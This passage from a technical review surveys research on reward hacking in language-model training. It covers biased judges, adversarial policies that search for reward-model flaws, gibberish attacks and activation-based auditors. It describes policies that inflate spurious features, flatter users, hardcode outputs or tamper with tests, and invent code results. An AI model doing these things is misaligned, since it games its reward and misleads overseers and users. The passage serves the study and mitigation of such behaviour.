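Wang, Hao and colleagues call their environment CHERRL. It scores each response twice. One judge grades the response against written criteria, and another checks for a single chosen feature, adding a bonus when it finds it:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b,\qquad b\in\{0,1\}.$$

The policy trains on $J_{\text{biased}}$ with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main runs, while the researchers track $J_{\text{clean}}$ separately. The bonus is unrelated to the task, so any rise it causes in the feature is inflation of a spurious feature.

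The experiments tested four biases on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical questions), with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The lexical bias favored particular words, the tone bias favored kind closing phrases, the self-praise bias favored answers that praised themselves, and the format bias favored a strict three-part structure.

Wang, Hao and colleagues define the onset of exploitation as the first step at which both the gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of top-scoring responses that contain the feature pass their thresholds. The step varied slightly across twelve combinations of thresholds, and they report the most common value.

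They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. This is the odds of finding the feature in successful responses divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones, so 1 means no association. If 10% of unsuccessful responses praise themselves, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of successful ones do.

| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Success when asked for the feature | Benchmark change against unbiased training |
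|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 98.7% | −4.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 100% | −3.0 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 100% | −6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 66% | −6.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 95% | −11.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 95% | −9.6 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | never | – | 98.7% | – |
| HealthBench | Format | never | – | 66% | – |

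The last column gives the difference in points between the policy trained with the bias and one trained without it, on a benchmark for the same kind of task.

Within each dataset, the higher the odds ratio, the sooner the policy exploited the bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies successful answers, rewarding those answers also reinforces the feature, so the policy soon produces it often enough to collect the bonus. The rest of the reward discourages a feature found mostly in failures. If they are right, an early rise indicates that a feature often accompanies success, which is nearly the opposite of what people assume when they suspect fast-rising features of being spurious.

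In the benchmark results, the self-praise bias did the most damage on both datasets and was the last to appear. A developer who assumed that the first features to rise were the most likely to be spurious would have targeted friendly closings and stock phrases on HealthBench, and would have seen no sign of the worst bias for hundreds of steps.

The link between odds ratios and onset is weaker than the table suggests, though. It rests on six runs, and the highest odds ratio is only 1.09, so the early biases were roughly uncorrelated with success and the late ones were associated with failure. Wang, Hao and colleagues also reran two of the settings with a smaller and a larger bonus. With $\alpha$ at 0.3 and at 1.0, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench but a later onset. When they calculated the odds ratios from the first 30 steps instead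 of 60, the format bias had the higher one at every strength. Other differences between the two datasets may explain these results, but they do not support the paper's claim that the relationship holds at all strengths.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, give independent support for the general idea. They trained models on arithmetic with a checker that was correct except that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word or phrase. Phrases that were common at the start of training spread whether or not the answers containing them tended to be right. Rare phrases spread if they tended to accompany correct answers and faded if they tended to accompany wrong ones, even though the checker accepted both.

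The effect on accuracy depended on the behavior that came with the trigger word. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with the word but still did mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote code and made up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Under a correct checker, accuracy was 85.6%. These figures are from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. Neither word affects whether an answer is right, so both are equally spurious in themselves.

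### Finding a bias and exploiting it

Wang, Hao and colleagues separate discoverability, how soon a policy finds a bias, from exploitability, how fast the behavior grows afterwards. The format bias stands out for its slow growth. On VerInstruct, the share of responses with the required structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, while the lexical bias on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. To see why, they asked the untrained policy for each feature, in 300 trials per bias. It produced the favored words every time, but the strict format only 66% of the time. Tripling the bonus barely changed the growth of the format bias, so the policy's ability to write in that structure was probably the limit.

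The difficulty of producing a feature can be measured by how rare it is before training or by how often the policy fails to produce it on request, and CHERRL shows that these measures can disagree. The policy praised itself on request 95% of the time, yet self-praise set in more than 150 steps after format bias, which was much harder to produce. The policy had little reason to praise itself unprompted. A developer who estimated difficulty by asking for features would have expected self-praise to rise early.

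A larger bonus also made the biases appear earlier, as expected from the weight-to-cost ratio. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of the lexical bias on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70, and that of the format bias on VerInstruct from step 316 to step 262. The order of inflation thus depends on a feature's weight in the reward, its initial frequency, its association with success and the policy's skill at producing it, none of which measures how adding the feature affects true quality.

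### Features that stay flat

The policy never exploited two of the eight biases in CHERRL, although the judge's bonus was the same for all eight. Wang, Hao and colleagues think the behaviors were too rare on those tasks for the policy to find, and that it might have found them with longer training.

Tone rose faster than any other bias on HealthBench, where a warm closing suits a medical answer, but it never took hold on VerInstruct. Format rose on VerInstruct and stayed flat on HealthBench. Someone who saw only the VerInstruct runs would have wrongly concluded that the reward had no tone bias, and someone who saw only the HealthBench runs would have made the same mistake about format.

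Lyu and colleagues also trained a policy without planted patterns against the judge that accepts "{" on 63% of problems. In 76,800 training responses, it produced any of the 14 patterns only five times, and nothing inflated. Policies with the planted patterns, trained against the same judge, found an exploit in every run on hard problems. The judge's flaw was the same in both cases, and only the policies' habits differed. The result is reassuring about the policy without them, but a larger model, a longer run or a little contaminated fine-tuning data could expose the flaw.

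Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the harm from a checker's error depends less on how often the error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. They also note that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Both of the main experiments here did too.

A feature can also stay flat because the policy is exploiting a different one. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. The rules covered only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out which facts settled each decision and score each explanation exactly. One imperfect proxy checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant extra facts.

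Two policies trained on this proxy ended up citing 7.5 and 8.6 facts on average. In one typical late response, the policy cited eight facts when three would have been enough. The proxy score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Word counts showed nothing unusual, so a developer watching length, the best-known sign of trouble, would have seen no reason to worry. The number of citations also rose under another proxy that had a different flaw but likewise ignored irrelevant facts. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that policies exploit excessive scores for behaviors they can reach.

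### A possible shortcut in the training data

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, tested for a shortcut that came from the data rather than the judge. GooseReason-0.7M contains 700,000 multiple-choice questions for reinforcement learning. In each question, the correct option is a passage hidden from a real document, and a language model wrote the wrong options. A policy could therefore, in principle, earn reward by choosing whichever option sounds least like a language model.

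Xin first tested whether a classifier could tell original options from synthetic ones using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Its AUROC was 0.562 overall, slightly better than guessing, and 0.416 on code, worse than guessing. In the ten code questions Xin inspected by hand, each wrong option was the correct code with a single change, such as < turned into >, so original and synthetic options looked almost the same.

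She then trained two copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on the original questions and one on a version in which a language model had reworded every option. The rewording was meant to remove the stylistic difference. For code, the rewording changed only names, comments and layout, since a full paraphrase might have repaired the deliberate errors.

Both policies then took a test with every option reworded, and another in which one of the wrong options had its untouched wording restored. The exploitation gap is the drop in accuracy between the two:

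$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{reworded}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{one option restored}}.$$

If training on the original questions had taught the policy to judge options by their style, its gap should have been larger than that of the policy trained on reworded questions. It was smaller, at 0.021 against 0.027. Xin concludes that the policy left a detectable artifact unexploited under this training budget.

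The budget was very small, and both policies had barely learned the task. They scored 0.283 and 0.299 on the original questions and 0.212 and 0.233 on the reworded ones, where guessing among four options gives 0.25. With 900 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.013, so the 0.006 difference between the two policies' drops in accuracy is well within chance. Each policy also trained only once. The rewording may itself have made the questions harder, since both policies lost about seven percentage points on the reworded test, including the one trained on reworded questions.

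Xin's training lasted 60 steps, with at most 960 responses in all. In CHERRL, the quickest bias emerged at step 68, and each exploit in the main experiment of Lyu and colleagues earned at least 234 rewards before it spread. Xin's policies were therefore unlikely to find a faint stylistic cue in 60 steps, even if longer training would have taught them to rely on it.

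## How does adversarial training turn a policy's exploits into training labels?

In adversarial training, developers pair an exploit with a better response, label the exploit as rejected, and retrain the reward model on the pair. Optimization only finds responses that the reward model scores highly, so developers need other evidence that a response is bad. Methods differ mainly in where they get that evidence.

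### The 2016 proposal

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, proposed the idea under the name "adversarial reward functions". A learning agent gains from any flaw in its reward function, and a fixed reward function can't respond. The paper suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that searches for situations that the learning system rates as high reward but a human labels as low reward. It compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. It added that the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense".

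The agenda also suggested combining several reward functions, because a combination may be harder to exploit than a single one. It warned that some bad behaviours might still score highly on all of them.

The 2016 agenda did not implement its adversarial proposal, and having people label every suspicious case would be expensive. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-RM, which replaces the human labeller with a second reward model.

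### How Adv-RM builds its pairs

Adv-RM trains an extra policy, the adversarial policy, to find responses that a target reward model overrates. Let $R_1$ be the target's score and $R_2$ the score of a second reward model, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $T(x)$ be the average $R_1$ score of the SFT policy's responses to prompt $x$. The adversarial policy trains on

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

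The constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The weight $\lambda$ was 8, 10 or 12 in the experiments.

A simpler objective would reward any difference between the two models' scores, but the policy could then find responses that both models score highly and one scores higher. Suppose response A scores 3 with the target and 1 with the second model, and response B scores 0.5 and −1. The plain difference favours A, by 2 to 1.5, although both models rate A above average. With $\lambda=10$, A earns $3 - 10 \times 1 = -7$ and B earns $0.5 - 10 \times (-1) = 10.5$, so the policy moves towards B, which the second model rates below average.

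The rest of the procedure turns these responses into training data:

1. Train the adversarial policy with reinforcement learning and collect the responses it writes along the way.
2. Keep a response only if the target scores it above $T(x)$ and its value of $R_1-\lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for SFT responses. If those values followed a normal distribution, about one SFT response in 40 would pass.
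3. Pair each surviving response with an SFT response to the same prompt that the target scores above the SFT average. Label the SFT response as preferred and the adversarial one as rejected.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model and repeat. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and Bukharin and colleagues stopped.

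The label on each new pair contradicts the target reward model's ranking, because the model scores the rejected response higher than the preferred one. If the rejected response scores one point higher, the model assigns the label a probability of 27%, and its loss is 1.31.

No person checks these labels. They are right only if SFT responses with above-average scores are decent, and if strong disagreement between the reward models means that a response is bad.

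### High reward alone was weak evidence

To test the attack, Bukharin and colleagues used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reference. They relabelled a preference dataset with this model, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the result. The two differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data.

An attack succeeded under the strict criterion if the target scored the response above the SFT average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below that average. On training prompts, Adv-RM succeeded 92.9% of the time.

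Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with plain over-optimization, which trains an ordinary policy on the target reward for far too long. They trained for three times the number of steps that produced the best policy, and only 2.9% of the resulting responses met the strict criterion. On held-out prompts, 100% of Adv-RM's responses met it, compared with 1.3% for over-optimization. The over-optimized policy had learned quirks such as excessive formatting, but it often still wrote good answers.

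They then attacked three large reward models that scored near the top of a public benchmark. Four people compared the responses for 50 samples per method, without knowing which method had produced them. An attack now counted as successful if the target favoured the attack response and the annotators favoured the other one, with no further conditions.

| Target reward model | Success of plain over-optimization | Success of Adv-RM | A flaw that Adv-RM found |
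|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | High scores despite nonsense in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | High scores for text without punctuation |

If a developer had skipped the second reward model and labelled every over-optimized response as the worse of its pair, the annotators would have agreed with about one label in five. Most of the new data would then have taught the reward model to penalize responses that were no worse than the SFT policy's. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) raises the same concern about label noise and warns against treating every high-reward response as an exploit.

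These rates depend on how much optimization pressure the policy was under. The real-model runs lasted 240 steps, and the curves of Gao and colleagues suggest that a longer run would have produced worse responses, making more of the labels correct. Stopping early yields responses whose high scores are partly deserved.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Against the 70-billion-parameter target, human annotators rated 83% of Adv-RM's attacks as successful, compared with 71% for the language model DeepSeek-R1 and 24% for Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the same responses may also fool the language-model judges, in which case those judges' figures understate the attack's success rate.

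Removing any one of three components lowered Adv-RM's strict success rate on training prompts. The rate fell from 92.9% to 73.3% without the final filter, to 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold on the target's score. The drop to zero probably happened because the policy could then earn reward by writing text that both models score low.

The result with equal weights matters most for judging whether optimization pressure can identify spurious features. When $\lambda$ is 10, lowering the second model's score by one point increases the adversarial policy's reward ten times as much as raising the target's score by one point. The policy is mainly searching for responses that the second model scores very low, among those that the target scores above average. The second model provides the evidence that a response is bad, and optimization finds the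 cases where the target still scores it well.

### What disagreement between reward models measures

Many researchers had already used disagreement within a group of reward models, called an ensemble, as a warning sign, often by subtracting it from the reward during policy training. Bukharin and colleagues checked whether disagreement tracks quality by comparing it with the gold score. On ordinary SFT responses the correlation was −0.05, so a penalty on disagreement would mostly have added noise to training. Greater disagreement went with lower quality on responses from the adversarial policy, where the correlation was −0.70.

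The two models trained on the same comparisons in a different order. On familiar responses, the gaps between their scores are probably small, random effects of training that have little to do with quality. The adversarial policy produces much larger gaps by searching for responses that one model scores very low, and in this set-up the gold model usually scored them low too. The correlation of −0.70 therefore holds for responses selected for disagreement between the two models, and an ordinary policy may produce few of them.

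Adv-RM can also miss responses that every reward model in the ensemble overrates, because its search gets no reward for finding them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to learn the same preferences, including a preference for length. Two copies that differ only in their random seed should share almost all of these preferences.

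*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no method using only the scores can remove this blind spot. Suppose two reward models each give a padded response two points more than a short one. The padded response may really be two points better, or the responses may be equally good and both models may share a two-point error. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is every statistic computed from them. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or an extra assumption about the errors.

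They also show that disagreement and risk can move in opposite directions. Let each of $J$ reward models make an error $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and $u_j$ is particular to model $j$, with all these parts independent. The variance of the error in the average score, and the expected disagreement, are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

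With two models, a shared variance of 1 and a particular variance of 0.1, the error variance is 1.05 and the disagreement is only 0.05. With no shared error and a particular variance of 1, the error variance falls to 0.5 and the disagreement rises to 0.5. The ensemble with more disagreement is safer because its errors partly cancel when a developer averages the scores. An exploit of the shared part $c$ produces no disagreement.

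Reward models in real ensembles seem to share much of their error. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models together had about as much error as 1.5 independent ones would. They measured error against another learned judge, whose noise looks the same as shared error, so the true figure could be somewhat higher than 1.5. On mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers, they used five reward models to pick the best of 32 candidate answers. Compared with using a single model, averaging all five overstated the chosen answer's score less, but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points. The policy that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, which left little room to improve.

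*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgments of several evaluators. The policy's accuracy on school mathematics rose and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept increasing. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed even though the answers were wrong. Training with a single evaluator had led to the same late collapse, and the ensemble only made the reward curve smoother.

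### What retraining gains

Adv-RM's pairs improved the policies trained afterwards, mainly by delaying their decline. With real preference data, policies trained on the corrected reward model stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional reward model. In the synthetic set-up, the best gold score during training was only slightly higher, and most of the benefit was that the score did not fall later. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%. That benchmark mostly contains ordinary responses, so it is a poor test for a flaw that appears under optimization pressure.

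This robustness requires more computation. Conventional training used 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds another 192 for the adversarial policy and 32 for the new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672 GPU-hours, three times the conventional amount.

Performance was best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and got worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial responses resemble one another, so a reward model trained on too many of them overfits to a few kinds of failure.

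This lack of variety also limits what we can conclude when an attack stops working. After two rounds, the corrected reward model resisted Adv-RM's own search, but other attacks might still succeed. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that Adv-RM's corrected models have not been tested against standard attacks. In their experiments, robustness to one attack often did not carry over to another.

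Researchers attacked reward models by editing a rejected response, for up to 512 steps, until it outscored the preferred one. One attack uses the reward model's gradients to choose which words to swap. Training against it cut its success rate from 95% to 68%. But when a language model proposed the swaps instead, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, although it needed 76 edits on average rather than 49.

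Tamber and colleagues get labels without a second reward model by changing a response in ways that shouldn't improve it, such as scrambling characters or inserting an unrelated sentence. They penalize the reward model whenever it scores the changed version higher than the original. But the method covers only the kinds of damage that the developer chose in advance, whereas an adversarial policy finds exploits without that guesswork.

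Combining several kinds of damage helped in real policy training. A language-model judge preferred policies trained on the combined reward model in about 46% of comparisons under both weak and stronger KL penalties. It preferred policies trained on an ordinary reward model in about 43% under the weak penalty and 39% to 40% under the stronger one, and the rest were ties. Policies trained on the combined model also moved less from their starting point. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on ordinary held-out pairs than the untreated one, yet it produced better policies. As with the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested, performance on ordinary responses was a poor guide to performance under pressure.

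A new opponent can reveal flaws that an earlier one missed. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* applies this idea to models that check mathematical reasoning step by step. It trains the checker against an opponent model because a checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes tends to miss newer and subtler ones.

Developers also use the approach when the reward is a program rather than a model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from Xiaomi, describes coding agents that earned reward by finding the published fix for a bug instead of working out a repair. The developers ran a "hack agent" against their training environments until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any of them. They also turned early cases of reward hacking into training examples for the model, which they say improved its alignment. Unlike Adv-RM's pairs, which change the reward, these examples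 change the policy's behavior directly.

### Letting the reward model guide the search

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) also searches for a reward model's failures, but without training an adversarial policy or consulting a second reward model. Its method, REFORM, labels each response according to which policy wrote it. A policy trained on the preference data should write responses of the preferred kind, and one trained on the same data with every label reversed should write responses of the rejected kind.

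REFORM then steers each policy towards text that the reward model misjudges. To produce a good response with a low score, it looks at the five most probable next tokens under the well-behaved policy and chooses the one that gives the partial response the lowest reward:

$$y_i=\arg\min_{t\,\in\,\text{top-5}} \; r_\phi\big(x,[y_{<i},t]\big).$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the text so far and $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. Another term is meant to keep the text fluent. To generate a bad response with a high score, REFORM uses the policy with reversed preferences and chooses the token with the highest reward. The reward model normally scores complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide.

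REFORM searches the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already predicts most confidently, because Pathmanathan found earlier that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. It keeps a variant only if it reverses the reward model's ranking, then adds the corrected pair to the training data. On one safety dataset, this increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. RRM, which pairs responses with unrelated prompts, used 340,296 pairs.

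REFORM looks for both bad responses that the reward model overrates and good responses that it underrates, so it finds errors that an adversarial policy cannot. A policy under optimization pressure moves towards high-scoring responses, which reveals only the overrated ones.

To measure the gain, Pathmanathan and Huang altered preferred test responses in four ways, including padding and misspelling, and checked how much less often the reward model ranked them first. The version published at the ACL conference in 2026 reports an average improvement of 35% to 45% in tests with a Mistral and a Qwen model. On unaltered pairs, accuracy dropped slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. The new model had to be trained from scratch, because fine-tuning the old one on the new pairs alone left its accuracy at 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

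The labels can be unreliable. In one published example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The preferred response suggests glitter or confetti, and the rejected one suggests dirt or cat litter. REFORM's "preferred" variant is a garbled refusal full of spelling mistakes, which the reward model scored at −3.56, against 0.73 for the rejected response. Training on such a pair would teach the reward model to prefer an incoherent refusal to a readable answer. Pathmanathan and Huang used other language models to check that the variants belonged to the right class, but on these datasets they checked for harmlessness, and a garbled refusal is harmless. They say that an extra round of human labelling could improve the data.

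They also considered whether a reward model that tolerates misspellings and clutter would lead a policy to produce them. They argue that the KL penalty, or choosing among responses from an unmodified policy, keeps such text out. REFORM's reward model therefore relies on another part of training to keep responses readable, and this protection weakens as the penalty is reduced.

### Flaws that ordinary training may never reach

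Less constrained searches find stranger failures. When REFORM considers ten or more candidate tokens instead of five, it finds more bad responses with high scores, but they become less readable. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the text be readable.

In the TOMPA attack, a policy writes ordinary text and a fixed rule replaces each token with a different one. One version of the rule shuffles the vocabulary at random. The reward model scores only the scrambled text, and that score becomes the policy's reward. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty then trains the policy to write sentences that the rule turns into high-scoring gibberish. TOMPA needs only the target reward model's scores, whereas Adv-RM also needs a second reward model.

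Zhang and colleagues attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They sampled eight gibberish attack responses for each of 100 prompts and compared them with GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

| Text scored | Mean reward | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| TOMPA, reading one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% |
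| TOMPA, with a shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% |

One winning response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog consisted largely of repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat". Random tokens scored badly, so the reward model doesn't simply favour unfamiliar text. Before training, only about 1% of the shuffled responses outscored GPT-5's answers, and optimization was needed to find the patterns that did. Length also mattered in the version that reads one model's token numbers with another's vocabulary, where the average reward was about 7 for responses cut to 1,792 tokens and above 30 for the full 2,048.

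An ordinary policy would be very unlikely to find these patterns because it starts from fluent answers and almost never writes long runs of multilingual fragments and code. The flaw's exposure, as Lyu and colleagues define it, is therefore close to zero, even if the reward model scores such text very highly.

Readable exploits are much harder to label than gibberish, which any reader can tell doesn't answer the question. The annotators' verdicts on over-optimized responses showed this difficulty, but readable exploits are the ones an ordinary policy is likely to produce. Zhang and colleagues propose adding TOMPA's examples to adversarial training but have not yet tested whether this helps. If Adv-RM's limit of about 1,000 useful pairs holds more widely, gibberish could displace the examples a developer needs of exploits the policy could find.

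## Can exploitation be detected inside the reward model?

A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B turns a response into 4,096 numbers, called activations, which the last layer reduces to a single score. An exploit and a good answer can get the same score from quite different activations, so a developer may be able to tell them apart by examining the activations, without retraining the reward model.

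Detecting exploitation inside the reward model requires some idea of what its activations look like on a good answer. One method trains a classifier on activations from examples of good answers and exploits. Another measures how far a response's activations are from those of the SFT policy's responses. Both could mistake an unfamiliar kind of good answer for an exploit.

### A Hacker against an Auditor

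The classifier comes from Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA). In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Mohammad Beigi and colleagues freeze a reward model and train two other models around it. The Hacker starts as a copy of the SFT policy and learns to score highly. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's activations $h$ for a response and outputs $A(h)$, the probability that the response is genuine. The Hacker maximizes

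$$R_\theta(x,y)+\lambda_A\log A(h_{x,y})-\beta_H\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}),$$

where $R_\theta$ is the reward model's score and $H$ is the Hacker's distribution over responses. If the Auditor is certain that a response is genuine, the middle term is zero. If it gives a probability of 0.1, the Hacker loses 1.15 points at the paper's setting of $\lambda_A=0.5$. The Hacker therefore has to find responses that score well and also pass as genuine. The KL penalty keeps it close to ordinary language, and so away from gibberish like TOMPA's.

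The two models have to improve at a similar pace. If the Auditor gets far ahead, every response the Hacker produces is penalized and the Hacker learns nothing. After a warm-up, the Auditor updates only while the Hacker fools it more than half the time. The Auditor also trains on a store of up to 1,000 older Hacker responses, so it doesn't forget exploits the Hacker has stopped using.

### Deciding which responses are exploits

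The Auditor needs labelled examples of genuine and exploitative responses. For the genuine ones, Beigi and colleagues use the preferred responses from the preference data, after validating them against task-specific ground truth. They say this validation reduces circularity. The reward model learned from the same preferences, so without the check the Auditor could inherit the annotators' mistakes.

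The Hacker's responses are harder to label, because some of them score highly by being good. ARA compares each one with the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt. Let $u_x$ be the direction from the rejected response's activations to the preferred one's, scaled to length 1, and let $\Delta h$ be the step from the rejected response's activations to those of the Hacker's response $y_h$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

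$$C=\frac{u_x\cdot\Delta h}{\|\Delta h\|},\qquad G=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{R_\theta(y_h)-R_\theta(y_w)}{|R_\theta(y_w)-R_\theta(y_l)|}\right),\qquad S=(1-C)\,G.$$

$G$, the excess reward, is how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, in units of the gap between the original pair. $C$ is 1 if the Hacker moved in the same direction as the human preference, 0 if it moved at right angles and −1 if it moved the opposite way. A response gets a high $S$ only if it outscores the preferred response and moves in a different direction from the human preference.

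Suppose activations consisted of just two numbers, and the reward model added a point for each unit of either. The rejected response lies at (0, 0) and scores 1, and the preferred response lies at (1, 0) and scores 2. The Hacker writes two responses, at (2, 1) and (0, 3), that both score 4. $G$ is 2 for both. The response at (2, 1) has a $C$ of 0.89, so its $S$ is 0.21, while the response at (0, 3) has a $C$ of 0, so its $S$ is 2. ARA treats the response at (0, 3) as an exploit and leaves the other out of the Auditor's training data.

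Beigi and colleagues trained Auditors on exploits chosen in different ways to see how much each part contributes. The table gives each Auditor's AUROC, averaged over sycophancy, length bias and cheating on code, and the exploitation rates of policies later trained under it.

| Hacker responses used as exploits | AUROC | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.74 | 40.3% | 27.9% |
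| High $1-C$ only | 0.70 | 41.0% | 25.8% |
| High $G$ only | 0.78 | 38.1% | 21.7% |
| High $S$ | 0.82 | 36.4% | 18.4% |
| Confirmed by task-specific checks | 0.80 | 37.2% | 19.8% |

Excess reward accounts for most of the detection performance, and adding the direction improves it by 0.04. Labelling every Hacker response as an exploit also works fairly well, although doing the same for plain over-optimization would have mislabelled most responses. The Hacker searches for exploits much harder than an ordinary over-trained policy does, so a high score from it is stronger evidence of exploitation.

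The formula also did about as well as direct checks without needing a gold reference for the exploits, though it still needed one for the genuine examples.

### Scaling the reward

Ordinary policy training then begins again from the SFT policy, with the Auditor frozen. Its probability scales the reward:

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=R_\theta(x,y)\cdot A(h_{x,y})^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly the gate reduces reward, and was 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all high-scoring. Average reward was similar for the two groups, at 0.91 and 0.89, but the Auditor's average probability was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. GPT-4, judging from the text alone, separated them less well, at 0.78 and 0.34. With $\gamma=2$, a response at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one at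 0.21 keeps 4%.

The multiplication works only if scores are positive. Shrinking a score of −2 towards zero would reward the exploit, so a developer has to rescale the scores first.

The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy test measures how often the policy gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means writing the expected outputs into a program or tampering with its tests, as classified by GPT-4.

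| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Coding problems solved | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% | 142 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% | 341 |
| PPO with an InfoRM reward model | 43.7% | 65.2 | 36.1% | 36.0% | 206 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% | 198 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% | 184 |
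| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% | 157 |

ARA brought sycophancy almost back to the SFT policy's level and scored only 0.6 points lower than PPO on helpfulness. Code gaming fell by two thirds but was still nearly five times as common as in the SFT policy.

The retrained reward model is the most informative comparison because it uses the Hacker's responses but leaves out the Auditor. It beats Adv-RM on every measure of exploitation, which suggests that the Hacker finds more relevant exploits. It still trails ARA by 13.9 points on code gaming. Beigi and colleagues explain that retraining is a one-time fix that the policy eventually gets around, while the Auditor acts throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen during policy training, so its advantage may come instead from the many rounds it spent training against a Hacker that was trying to evade it.

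*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) also reports that, in clinical counseling and creative writing, retraining the reward model on the bad habits it had encouraged did not stop the exploitation. Its method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties that it discovers and updates while the policy trains. Dynalize can act only after an exploit appears in the responses, and the paper suggests looking for earlier, internal traces in future work. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looks for such traces in the policy's activations, not the reward model's, and its monitor mostly agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts.

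### Exploits that carry over

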